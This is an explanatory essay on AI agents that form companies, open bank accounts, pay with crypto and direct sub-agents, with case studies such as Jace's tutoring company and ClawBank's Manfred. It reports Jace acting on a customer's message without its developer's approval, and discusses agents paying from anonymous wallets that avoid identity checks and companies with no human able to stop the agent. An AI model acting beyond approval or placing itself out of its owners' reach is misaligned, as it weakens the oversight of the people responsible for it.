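# AI agents that form companies, direct sub-agents and raise money

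## What an AI-run company is and how to judge a claim that one exists

An AI-run company is a registered company in which one or more AI agents make the daily decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email, program code or a payment account. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) uses a marketing example to explain how an agent differs from an ordinary text generator. A text generator drafts an advertisement when a marketer asks for one, while an agent with the same brief would find likely customers, write to them, run the campaign, study the replies and change its approach without anyone asking for each step.

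An agent can also start or direct other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of its work. A lead agent splits a goal into tasks, assigns them and combines the results. For example, a lead agent opening an online shop might give one sub-agent the product pages and another the customer email. Both terms describe software and don't imply a legal position such as director or employee.

### Why a company is useful to an agent

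A legal person is any person or entity that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Humans have this status from birth, and a company usually gets it when a government registry accepts its papers. An AI agent is not a legal person. The law treats it as software that someone owns or licenses, so it cannot own money in a bank account or enter a contract in its own name.

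A company fills that gap, much as a monastery did for medieval monks. The monks took vows of poverty and could own nothing, yet a monastery needed land and buildings, so canon law treated it as a person separate from the monks. When an agent directs a company, the company owns the money and is the party to the contract, while the agent chooses what to buy and what to promise.

Much of the discussion concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a US form of company whose owners, called members, set most of its rules in an agreement among themselves. Its manager is whoever has legal authority to run it, and need not be a member. (A corporation instead has shareholders who own it and a board of directors that oversees it.) Because owning and managing are separate roles, members can leave the daily decisions to software and still keep the profits. A human may even remain the legal manager while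 an agent makes the decisions.

Limited liability is the rule that owners normally lose only what they put in, whatever the company owes. Capitalisation is the money and assets the company holds to meet its obligations. If an agent orders $50,000 of stock for a company that holds $500, the supplier can normally claim only against the $500, not the owners' savings. Courts sometimes hold the owners personally liable, but a supplier cannot count on that. Anyone dealing with an AI-run company therefore needs to know what the company holds and who backs it, as well as how capable the agent is.

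### Three arrangements that reports confuse

A headline about a company that an AI "created" or "runs" may refer to any of three quite different things.

The most common case is a person who uses AI to run a firm. One example is Swan AI, an Israeli startup that sells automated sales outreach. Its chief executive, Amos Bar-Joseph, announced in March 2025 that its three founders aimed to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else, relying instead on more than twenty AI agents. The founders still own the firm and set its course. The product also relies on people, since when a prospect wants a meeting, the agent books one with the client's own salesperson.

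In a different arrangement, people own the company and an AI agent manages it. The agent sets prices, picks suppliers and answers customers, while the owners collect the profit and seldom step in. A draft bill in Delaware would give this arrangement its own legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

Finally, a company could have no human owner. Its surplus would stay in the company or go to another entity that no person owns, and no human would have an owner's power to close it. Legal scholars disagree about whether existing US company law allows this.

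The line between using AI and leaving management to it is blurred, but Bohnsack and de Wet's four-level scale helps. The lowest level is the established firm, where people make every decision. In an AI-augmented firm, software supports decisions that people still make. In a firm with a "human in the loop", agents do the core work while people set objectives and intervene selectively. The top level is what they call an autonomous business model, where people keep only high-level oversight. A company becomes AI-run somewhere around the human-in-the-loop stage, when people stop approving each decision and instead handle exceptions.

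The scale measures who makes decisions, not who owns the company, so a company with ordinary human shareholders could sit at the very top. Bohnsack and de Wet add that even in an agent-driven firm, "human judgement and governance remain the final authority". Their paper is mainly conceptual. Their account of Swan relies on the startup's own material, and they guess that it "likely" operates with a tiny human team. Their other example is an imagined future for the airline Ryanair.

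### A test of six acts

In practice, the arrangements differ in who performs six acts. A reader can judge a claim by asking who performed each act and what record proves it, preferably a record from someone with no stake in the claim.

| Act | What to ask | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the business | Did a person name the trade, market or product before the agent started? | The full instructions and the agent's activity log, from the first message |
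| Filing the papers | Who filled in the form, who paid, and whose details are on it? | The registry entry, the filing service's receipt and the agent's log |
| Signing contracts | Which legal person does the contract bind, and who accepted the terms for it? | The contract or order confirmation, with the parties' names |
| Holding the money | Whose name is on the account, and who can move money without another's approval? | Account-opening papers, access permissions and statements |
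| Owning the profits | Who has the right to the surplus? | The members' agreement or share register |
| Being able to stop the agent | Who can cut off its computing, passwords and payment rights? | A list of who controls each account, and a log of a shutdown that worked |

An agent and a human often share a single act. For example, an agent may fill in a form that a human then pays for, and an honest answer says what each of them did. Records are also limited as evidence, since a registry entry proves that a company exists but not who typed the application.

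These acts are not equally important. An agent could choose the business, file the papers and accept contracts for a company that one person wholly owns, so those acts show only how much work the agent did. Whether the company has human owners depends only on who has the right to the profits. The power to stop the agent is the least likely to be mentioned in publicity, but it probably matters most to a banker or regulator, because the person who holds it is the one to call when something goes wrong.

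### Jace and the maths tutoring company

The startup Zeta Labs built Jace, an agent, to operate a web browser. The only first-hand account of Jace's company is Zeta Labs' own blog post, *Our AI has started a math tutoring company* (11 June 2024). An earlier copy of the post names Rafał Szlendak as the author, and a later copy names someone else.

The developer told Jace to set up a maths tutoring company, which he had already named Fermat Academy, and to win a first client "by any means necessary". Jace then wrote the plan for the business the developer had chosen.

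The agent contributed most to the filing. It chose Doola, an online company-formation service, citing its speed, simplicity, reliability and availability in Germany, where the developer lived. It asked him for his personal details and started AWA-1, Zeta Labs' web-browsing agent, which filled in the whole form. This is a minimal example of a lead agent directing a sub-agent. A browser fault kept AWA-1 from reaching the payment page. The filing went in shortly afterwards, and the developer said he preferred to handle large card payments himself anyway. He expected the formation to be final "very soon", so his post describes a pending application. It gives no company number or place of registration.

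The developer and Jace won the client together. The developer listed parents he knew and friends who might know somebody who needed lessons. He told Jace to email them, present Fermat Academy as the first company an AI had created, and invite them to become its first customer. One parent accepted. This is weak evidence that Jace can sell, since the prospects were the developer's own acquaintances and the novelty of an AI-created company was part of the pitch. The post mentions no contract, price or terms. The developer took part in the lesson and seems to have taught it.

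Jace's most independent act came minutes before that lesson. The client, whom the post calls Mr. Osman, had looked through the problem set and replied that it was too hard, unaware that he was writing to software. Jace searched for easier problems and sent him a link. The developer found out only when he opened Jace's message thread, and he and the client used the new problems. The agent had dealt with a customer without approval, on a small matter and with a good result. Less comfortably, the episode also shows that a customer can negotiate with an agent without knowing it.

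The post describes no bank account, no fee from Mr. Osman, no members and no arrangement for shutting Jace down. The developer or Zeta Labs most likely owned whatever the registry created, since the developer's details were on the form. He could presumably have stopped Jace by giving it no more instructions, since he prompted the plan, the emails to parents and the message with the lesson link one by one. On this evidence, Fermat Academy was a case of a person using AI to start a firm and leaving substantial clerical work to the agent.

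The developer had called the exercise "more a research project" than something that had to work, and admitted that Jace "occasionally does really stupid things". Later accounts made stronger claims. In a press release dated 13 June, Zeta Labs (2024) announced $2.9 million of investment and wrote that it had tested Jace by asking it to create a company "on its own". Zeta Labs now claimed that Jace had registered the business and made its "first revenue" within two weeks, and called the result the "world's first AI-created company". But it also described Jace leading "the user" through the business plan, which implies that a person was involved.

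The trade press went further the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Zeta Labs unveils JACE, an action-oriented generative AI assistant* (2024) attributed to the startup the claim that Jace could create a company "fully autonomously", gave the time as one week instead of two, and said the agent needed no guidance. PYMNTS's *AI Agent Helpers Gain Traction as Zeta Labs Raises $2.9 Million* was more careful, keeping the two weeks and the word "reportedly", but it too relied on Zeta Labs, so the articles count as one source.

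The investors' money went to Zeta Labs, which two people had founded, and not to Fermat Academy. According to AI Engineer's *AI agents and workplace automation*, Zeta Labs now operates as Viktor and announced a further $75 million in May 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since Jace, so a browser fault in 2024 is a poor guide to what they can do now. The missing records still matter, because a far more capable agent could have filed the same form and left the same doubts about who owned the company and who could stop the agent.

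### VITAL and the seat on the board

An older claim, about a program called VITAL, proved weaker when examined. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invested in treatments for age-related disease, announced in *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014) that it had put the machine-learning program on its board. VITAL analysed databases of life science companies to predict which investments would succeed. The firm gave it "an equal vote on investment decisions" and credited it with informing two of them, in Pathway Pharmaceuticals and InSilico Medicine.

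The announcement already contained most of the qualifications. The firm had licensed the program only eight days earlier, and it described autonomous investing as a long-term goal. An analyst at Aging Analytics, the supplier, conceded that data on investment rounds, patents and clinical trials were not always available. The analyst also said that the programmers used fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth rather than yes or no) to estimate a company's chances. In Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures said the aim was "to draw attention" to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker. FIRSTonline reported that he said VITAL was not yet artificial intelligence.

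Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, called VITAL's vote "a gimmick" and saw no difference between the program voting and its making a suggestion on which the board then voted, as Klee reported in *This algorithm now sits on a venture capital firm’s board of directors*. That slightly overstates the case. Business Insider described VITAL as the sixth board member, and a sixth vote could turn a three-to-two majority among five humans into a tie, provided the vote counted in law. In *Hong Kong VC firm appoints AI to Board of Directors*, Goyal, a lawyer, accepted that the firm's bylaws might let VITAL vote on investments. But she pointed out that a director must also oversee the firm, which VITAL could not do, and bear legal responsibilities that nobody could assign to a program or insure. Hong Kong law in any case reserved directorships for human beings and, in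 some private companies, for other companies.

By 2017 the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, was telling the Nikkei newspaper that VITAL had observer status on the board and no voting rights. In Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, he credits the program with saving the fund from failure, because without it the fund would have invested in "overhyped projects". Both statements can be true, since advice can be very influential without having legal authority. On the test of six acts, VITAL was software the partners used, with at most a share in choosing investments for a business that people had already set up. Nothing in the announcement gave it the power to sign contracts, hold money or own profits.

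*A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) still cited VITAL as an earlier appointment of an AI board member, seven years after Kaminskiy had corrected that account by saying that VITAL had no vote. The paper dates from April 2024, when Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company had just added an AI called Aiden Insight to its board.

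## Registering a company and opening its accounts

In 2024 a browser fault kept Jace's sub-agent from reaching a payment page. As of 2026, several firms offer connections through which an agent can submit company papers, and in some cases apply for a bank account, without using a browser. The paperwork is no longer much of an obstacle, but an agent still needs a human whose identity the tax authority and the bank will accept.

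### The steps for a US LLC

The US has no single company registry, as Stripe's *How to register a UK company in the US* explains, so the founder first chooses a state. An agent can compare the states' fees and rules and recommend one. Delaware is a common choice because its LLC law is well documented, and Wyoming is popular with founders abroad. Neither state requires the founder to live there.

The company next needs a name that no other company already uses and that shows its legal form. The State of Ohio's *Form 533A* (2019), for example, accepted "limited liability company", "limited", "LLC" or "Ltd." An agent can search the state's database and choose an available name without human help.

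The company also needs a registered agent, which Ohio calls a statutory agent. This is the person or firm that accepts lawsuits and official letters on the company's behalf, and the term is unrelated to AI agents. For corporations, the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1701.07* (2025) requires a registered agent that is a firm to have a street address, not a post office box, where an individual who may accept court papers is generally present. Software cannot be physically present, but it can hire a commercial service whose staff are. The human involved at this step may therefore know nothing about the business.

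The articles of organisation, which Delaware calls a certificate of formation, create the company. They are short, and Ohio publishes only the company's name, registered agent and principal office address from them, according to BizReport's *How To File The Articles Of Organization In Ohio*. An AI agent can fill in the form and submit it online or through a formation service, though somebody has to pay the fee. Signing is harder, because on the 2019 Ohio form an authorised member, manager or representative of the company appointed the statutory (registered) agent, and software probably cannot be any of these in its own right. It is safest if the human who told the AI agent to file the articles signs them in his own name.

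The members then set out their rights and the manager's powers in an operating agreement, which they normally keep private. An agent can draft one in minutes, but the members have to adopt it, and a bank may ask to see it. This is also the document in which owners can hand daily decisions to software. ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, lists one that offers the arrangement for Wyoming companies. A human "sponsor" owns the company and passes an identity check once, while the operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. ClawHub flags this add-on as suspicious, so it is better evidence of how people think the arrangement could work than of a service anyone should use. (Whether the sponsor could later withdraw and leave an LLC with no members is a question for liability law.)

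The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues a company's federal tax number, called an employer identification number (EIN), on application through Form SS-4. An agent can complete the form, but the form must name a "responsible party". According to *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain infrastructure firm BlockEden.xyz, this must be a natural person with a taxpayer number who exercises ultimate effective control over the company. Founders abroad who have no US taxpayer number can still apply, but by telephone, fax or post instead of online. That may be one reason why reported waiting times differ so much. BlockEden.xyz describes a number that arrived in seconds, while Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* gives a wait of one to two weeks for founders who use the formation services Stripe Atlas or Clerky.

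A rule about control probably causes less trouble than it seems to for a company whose agent makes every decision, because an owner who can dismiss the agent and empty the account has ultimate control, even if he has not used it for months. The rule would be an obstacle for a company in which nobody held those powers. A developer who lent his name to a company he could not direct would also break the rule. The applicant signs the form under penalty of perjury, so a false entry exposes a human to prosecution.

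To open a company bank account, a human has to prove their identity. Banks that work through Synctera, a firm that connects software companies with banks, want the business's legal name, street address, EIN and proof of formation, which for an LLC means its articles of organisation. An agent can supply all of these. But banks must also verify the identity of anyone who owns more than 25% of the company, according to Wyoming LLC Attorney's *LLC Business Bank Account*, and they usually check whoever manages it too. If another company owns the LLC, the bank checks the people behind that company, so an agent that adds more companies to the ownership chain still needs a person with a passport or driving licence.

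The company also needs a payment processor, such as Stripe, to take card payments. Processors run their own identity checks, partly because they can lose money when a merchant takes customers' payments and disappears. Once a person has passed those checks, an agent can build the checkout page and handle refunds.

The Corporate Transparency Act required most companies to report their beneficial owners (the humans who ultimately own or control them) to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, but in March 2025 that agency exempted companies formed in the US. The filing service File.Business now tells its customers about the exemption, while BlockEden.xyz overlooks it and still counts the Act among the legal problems facing an agent's LLC. Banks have a separate duty to check their own customers, which still applies. The name of a human behind a US LLC is therefore most likely to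 be in the bank's file or the IRS's record of the responsible party, neither of which is open to the public.

### What doola, Meow and Naïve leave to people

doola is the formation service that Jace chose in 2024. On 30 April 2026 the company announced a connection to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to Replit, a coding platform, in doola's *Start a U.S. Company in Minutes Without Leaving Claude or Replit* (2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which an AI model can call outside services. The agent asks the founder for the details in conversation and passes them straight to doola's formation system, so it no longer has to find its way around a web form. It then gives the founder a link, and the founder pays on doola's own site. doola advertises a process handled "end-to-end through a single conversation", which overstates things a little. At launch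 the connection covered only Wyoming LLCs, and the agent's part was to collect the formation details.

Meow extends the agent's work to banking. Meow is a financial technology company, not a bank, and Grasshopper Bank provides the accounts (Meow, *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent*). *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced on 28 May that an agent could form a company in any US state, open its current account, issue a card and send a first invoice, all in one conversation. Ten days later Meow published *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), a walkthrough that is the most detailed account of the procedure.

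Claude asked Crawford what type of entity he wanted, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. To confirm the owner's identity, Crawford used his phone to give Plaid, an identity-checking firm, his social security number, driving licence and a selfie. Plaid sent Claude a token confirming the check, so Claude never received the documents. Claude filed the papers in Delaware and applied for the EIN. While waiting for the EIN, it prepared the bank application, then submitted it when the number arrived. After the partner bank finished its compliance review, the account number appeared in the chat. Claude then issued a virtual card with a monthly cap of $5,000 and sent an invoice.

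Crawford's account includes other human steps besides the identity check, which he calls "the only human-touch step". He also answered questions about the source of the company's funds, and he gave Claude the customer, amount and description for the invoice, which went to a friend who had agreed to receive it. He doesn't say who the responsible party on the tax form was (presumably Crawford himself), or mention a registered agent or an operating agreement. A company with one owner who has a US social security number is also the easy case, and Crawford warns that unusual ownership can bring a deeper review. Even so, he went from nothing to a working account with very little effort.

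Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* describes the identity check as the only step that needs a human, "by design, not by limitation". During the sign-up before it, Meow sends a passcode to a business email address, and the agent reads it in an inbox that its owner has given it access to. A bank can therefore no longer treat an answered email as a sign that a person is present.

For offshore companies, the agent also deals with the bank's compliance staff. Meow's *How an Offshore Entity Opens a US Business Account* describes an agent that prepares and submits the application, then uses the documents it holds to answer follow-up questions. The founder approves sensitive items by text message and reviews the final package. Meow says this cuts weeks of human handling to hours. A compliance officer might object, since follow-up questions are partly meant to test whether the customer understands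 their own business.

Arvanaghi writes that, by default, agents cannot move money on their own, and the owner decides whether to allow transfers and up to what limit. He also encourages customers to give each new project or agent its own company, account and card, so that a failure in one does little damage to the others. This is sensible for the owner but may be less attractive to a supplier, because the company that placed the order could be one of a dozen with the same owner, each holding very little.

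Naïve, a startup in Palo Alto, sells a similar bundle to software developers and announced $28.5 million of investment on 6 August 2026. A developer's coding agent writes one configuration file, and Naïve sets up the LLC, payment cards, email inbox, phone number and computing resources. The developer sets budgets and can require their own approval for sensitive actions. The launch announcement mentions identity checks on individuals and businesses but doesn't specify which people or businesses Naïve checks. Its claim that this setup lets agents "operate as distinct legal and economic entities" is wrong if taken literally, because only the LLC is a legal entity. The announcement also has no worked example like Crawford's, so there is less reason to rely on it.

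### Paying without a bank

An agent can also pay with crypto, such as stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. Whoever has a wallet's secret key can spend the tokens in it, and an agent can generate a key without giving anyone a name, date of birth or document. Bankless, a crypto publication, contrasts this with most AI platforms, which require identity verification and manual top-ups. An agent that runs out of credit on such a platform stops until a human adds more. If it had a funded wallet and the supplier accepted tokens, it could pay and continue.

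The agent usually faces an identity check again when it converts stablecoins into ordinary dollars, because the exchanges that do this generally have to verify who their customers are. A wallet is therefore most useful for buying things that other software sells, such as data or computing, and of little use for paying rent or taxes.

x402 is meant for purchases of that kind. SiliconANGLE describes it as an open standard for machine-to-machine payments that originated at Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange. Its name comes from an old web status code, 402, which means "payment required". When an agent requests a paid item, the seller's server replies with that code, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment, typically in a stablecoin, and repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server checks the payment and releases the item. The seller learns that a wallet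 has paid and may never learn who owns it.

Whether anyone else has a record of who owns an agent's wallet depends on where the wallet came from. The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto* describes an agent that pays for research through the x402 payment standard, using either the customer's main Coinbase account or a separate sandbox, so the exchange has a named customer on file. A developer who creates their own wallet can use the same standard without any identity check.

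AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets a merchant check that a person authorised an agent's purchase. The user signs a digital "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy, and the merchant and the payment firm can verify the signature. AP2 works with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins. The firm that issued the card or account still makes its own checks, so when an agent pays by card, a bank has normally identified the customer behind it. If the agent paid from an anonymous wallet, the signed mandate would prove only that the holder of some key had agreed.

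### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that gives software agents access to bank accounts and crypto wallets, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. A claim spread that month that Manfred had set up Aineko LLC in Ohio without direct instruction. Both names come from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, whose protagonist, Manfred Macx, has a robotic cat called Aineko.

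Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation" autonomously (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*). According to a BlockEden.xyz post, ClawBank's agent, Manfred, applied for an EIN through the IRS's website, then opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a wallet for more than 30 crypto assets. No human signed the founding documents, made a phone call or typed anything into the IRS's site, according to the same post.

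BlockEden.xyz objects that if ClawBank named Conder or another human as the responsible party, then a person controlled the company on record. If it did not, the form contained statements that the IRS would regard as inaccurate. Opening a bank account raises the same problem, because Manfred has no passport or driving licence to show.

A human owner is a much more likely explanation. Zipp's *ClawBank* describes a system that relies on outside providers for account creation and compliance, and such providers normally check a person's identity. The blog Rentier Digital claims that this person was Conder, who signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor" and would be liable for its debts, but it gives no source. An LLC doesn't need a guarantor to exist, so it is also unclear what document Conder would have signed.

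The state record should be the easiest thing to check. Anyone can search Ohio's register by company name, statutory agent or charter number, according to Topograph, a company-data firm. But neither Griffin nor BlockEden.xyz gives a charter number or reproduces the articles, the tax form or a bank document. An entry for Aineko LLC would confirm that the company exists and name its statutory agent. It might not show the owner, because ownership is often private in Ohio, according to File.Business. It also could not show what Conder had told Manfred to do.

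A later ClawBank announcement gives some idea of what Conder means by autonomy. ClawBank and Shodai, which makes software for agreements, reported that two agents with their own companies had negotiated and signed a Ricardian contract, an agreement that works as both legal text and computer code. The agents decided to trade a logo and agreed on the price and deadline. Conder denied that this was a scripted demonstration, but Unchained quotes him as saying, "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." If Manfred's company came about in the same way, "without direct instruction" would mean that a human set the task but nobody dictated the steps.

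| Act | What the evidence supports in Manfred's case |
|---|---|
| Choosing the business | A person chose it, since Conder said that Manfred "is built to trade crypto" |
| Filing the papers | ClawBank credits Manfred with all of it, but Griffin and BlockEden.xyz cite no activity log or receipt |
| Signing contracts | ClawBank's later agents used an ordinary e-signature service; any contract would bind their companies, not the agents |
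| Holding the money | The account is in the company's name, and a human very probably passed the bank's check |
| Owning the profits | No published members' agreement settles this; Conder or a firm of his is the likeliest owner |
| Being able to stop the agent | ClawBank names nobody; Conder presumably could, because his project runs the agent |

The clerical part of the story is quite believable, given what Crawford did with a commercial service a month later. If the story is accurate, Manfred went further than Jace, whose application to form a company was still pending when Zeta Labs wrote about it. Nothing supports the claim that the agent owns the company. The company had barely begun to do business, and Conder said the trading feature would be ready "perhaps by the end of this month". The main accounts also come from parties with something to sell. Zipp lists a ClawBank crypto token,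 which could benefit from publicity, and BlockEden.xyz sells infrastructure for the kind of wallet Manfred uses.

### What a registry entry proves

A US state registrar generally checks that the form is complete, the name is available and the fee has been paid. It does not normally check that the people named on the form exist or have agreed to be named. Ohio does not require LLCs to file annual reports, as Topograph points out, so an error in the register can go uncorrected for years. Delaware's proposed AIC would be an exception, because a committee would decide which companies to admit, according to Fortune (2026).

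A bank fraud in New Jersey shows how criminals can exploit such records. According to the IRS's *Eight individuals plead to roles in $11 million bank fraud conspiracy* (2026), the conspirators deposited or tried to deposit more than 100 stolen checks, worth over $11 million, between March 2023 and June 2025. Many were tax refunds from a pandemic programme for employers. The conspirators posed as the businesses or people named on the checks, often using business documents in those names. Eight pleaded guilty in July and August 2026. The IRS does not mention AI.

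Pape (2026) reported in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* that the ring changed existing records in the state's registry or invented new ones, then opened accounts as the payee at about 30 institutions. Because the false details were in the registry, bank staff who checked the ring's documents against it could have found that they matched.

Other fraudsters allegedly set up new companies instead of altering existing records. LedeNews' *Maryland Man Admits to Role in Sophisticated Scheme to Defraud the IRS* reports the case of Gregory Dean, who pleaded guilty to wire fraud in West Virginia. Prosecutors alleged that his group had created companies with names similar to those on stolen Treasury checks. A registrar applying the usual tests would have had no reason to refuse them. A banker may therefore learn more from the age of a company's record and the date of its last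 change than from whether its certificate is genuine, but neither check replaces contacting the owner through an address or number that the applicant did not supply.

The United Kingdom requires a human much earlier in the process. Under the Companies Act 2006, every company must have at least one director who is a natural person. Its other directors may be companies, but not software. In November 2025 Companies House, the UK registry, also began requiring identity verification from new directors and from people who own or control more than a quarter of a company. Ohio does not run a comparable check on founders. A bank does so later, but only if the company applies for an account, so an LLC that held only a stablecoin wallet might never be checked.

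The British rule does not stop a director from leaving every decision to an agent. A director who does so still owes the company a director's legal duties, and his name is on the public register, so a creditor or regulator at least has a named person to contact.

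## Dividing the work among sub-agents

Jace delegated one job, a web form, to one sub-agent. An agent that launches a product has more to delegate, including research, programming, advertising and bookkeeping, and it then has to fit the results together. A team of agents does some jobs better than a single agent, but for many jobs it does no better and costs several times as much.

### How a lead agent hands out work

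Developers began arranging agents like the staff of a firm in 2023. ChatDev ran a software project as a series of conversations between agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. MetaGPT used similar roles, but its agents passed each other standard documents, such as a list of requirements and a design, instead of chatting. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) credit MetaGPT's fixed workflow with limiting the spread of invented facts from one agent to the next. These "companies" existed only inside the software, with no customers or bank accounts, and their developers had chosen the roles in advance.

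A newer type of lead agent chooses the roles itself. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one. When a user asks a question, the lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory. Otherwise the plan could be lost, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the agent's context window, the text it can take in at once. The lead agent then starts several sub-agents, which search in parallel, each with its own context window. When they report back, it combines their findings and decides whether to send out more. Finally, a separate agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

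Anthropic found that each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear limits to its task. At first the lead agent wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Early versions also started as many as 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic's developers then wrote rules of thumb into the lead agent's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

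### A product launch as an example

Suppose a small company wants to sell a browser add-on that turns emailed receipts into an expense report. Its owner gives the lead agent $5,000, thirty days and a target of fifty paying customers. The lead agent might divide the work like this.

| Sub-agent | What it delivers | Tools and information | How the lead agent checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ten rival products, with prices, features and common complaints | Web search | Opens some of the linked pages and compares the prices |
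| Coding | A working add-on | Code store and test server | Runs tests that the coding agent did not write |
| Marketing | A sales page and three advertisements | Feature list and advertising account | Compares each claim with what the add-on does |
| Finance | A price, a budget and a cash forecast | Research results and a read-only view of the bank account | Recalculates the totals and tries the forecast with half the sales |

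The research agent's instructions would cover the four points on Anthropic's list. Its objective is to find ten rival products. It should return a table with each product's monthly price in dollars and a link to the page that shows it. It should use the makers' pricing pages, not review sites. It should not suggest a price for the company's product, because that is the finance agent's job.

The lead agent also keeps the plan, the feature list and the agreed price in a shared file, and gives each sub-agent only the parts it needs. The coding agent, for example, does not need the advertisements. Sharing less saves tokens, but a sub-agent cannot account for information it was not given. Some tasks also have to wait for others. The finance agent needs the rivals' prices before it can set a price, and the marketing agent cannot take screenshots until the add-on runs.

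Sub-agents' work can be hard to check when they rely on each other's results. Suppose the research agent records a rival's price of $60 a year as $60 a month. The finance agent then sets the company's price at $40 a month, and the marketing agent advertises the add-on as the cheap option. Both have done their jobs properly with a wrong number, so the lead agent would not find the mistake by rechecking the finance agent's sums and would have to open the rival's page.

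When the lead agent merges the results, it has to check that the parts agree. If the coding agent dropped support for PDF receipts to meet the deadline, the sales page can't advertise them. The checkout also has to charge the price used in the forecast. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because components that all work as designed can still fail in combination.

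In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied how such teams go wrong. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model that most agents use.) They collected more than 1,600 records of what the agents did, called traces, from seven multi-agent frameworks. ChatDev was one of the seven, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the result. They developed this classification by closely analysing 150 traces, then used a language model to label the full set.

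The frameworks failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Models have improved a great deal since, so those rates are a poor guide to what a team would achieve now. The types of failure are probably more lasting. Cemri and colleagues didn't expect better models alone to remove them, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly organised group. One fix they tried was to check the result against the original goal as well as each sub-agent's task. This improved performance by 15.6%, according to Meiklejohn. In the product launch, the equivalent would be to check whether a stranger could find, buy and use the add-on.

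### What controlled comparisons found

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent has to give both the same resources, because a team that does more work may win for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to do this. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks under five structures, in 260 combinations. Every structure had the same tools, prompts and overall budget for reasoning.

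| Structure | How it works | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Successes per token, relative to one agent | Extra work from coordination errors (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Does everything in sequence | 46.6% | 7.2 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | Work alone; software joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 63% | 17.2 |
| Peers who discuss | Debate in rounds until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 35% | 7.8 |
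| Lead agent with workers | Lead agent assigns, checks and combines the work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 32% | 4.4 |
| Lead agent, with workers who also talk to each other | A mixture of the two structures above | 45.2% | 44.3 | 20% | 5.1 |

On average, teams that communicated completed about as many tasks as one agent but took roughly four to six times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response). Independent agents did worse, but they had no way to vote or compare answers and might do better with one.

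The averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, one agent scored 34.9% and a lead agent with workers scored 63.1%, a relative improvement of 81%. On a planning task in Minecraft, one agent scored 56.8%, a lead agent with workers scored 28.2%, and independent agents scored 17.0%. The effects were smaller on the other four sets of tasks. Agents that discussed the work as peers scored 9% higher than one agent on web research and 6% higher on routine office tasks. On software repairs, every kind of team did slightly or moderately worse than one agent.

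The traces suggest why dividing the work helped with the financial questions but not with the Minecraft task. For the financial questions, one sub-agent could read the news and regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and couldn't cover it all in depth. In the Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory everyone could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

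Kim and colleagues' 17-fold figure for coordination errors among independent agents is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that failures between agents caused. The task failure rates were much closer, at 63% for independent agents and 53% for a single agent, or about 1.2 times as high. A lead agent helped most with omissions. The rate at which agents overlooked something already established fell to 8.3%, from between 15.8% and 25.2% for a single agent. When the workers could also talk to each other, misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from 1.8% to 12.4%. Numerical errors also rose above the single agent's rate, which is a reason not to organise the finance work that way.

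None of these structures has several layers of managers, as a large human firm would. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains that a company might want them because a lead agent, like a human manager, can keep track of only so many workers before it becomes a bottleneck. Each added layer reduces the lead agent's load but also adds a summary in which details can be lost. An agent in the middle may also pass on a doubtful instruction without questioning it, because the instruction breaks no explicit rule. Anthropic put an AI chief executive above its shopkeeping agent in Project Vend, but that was a business trial and not a controlled comparison of structures.

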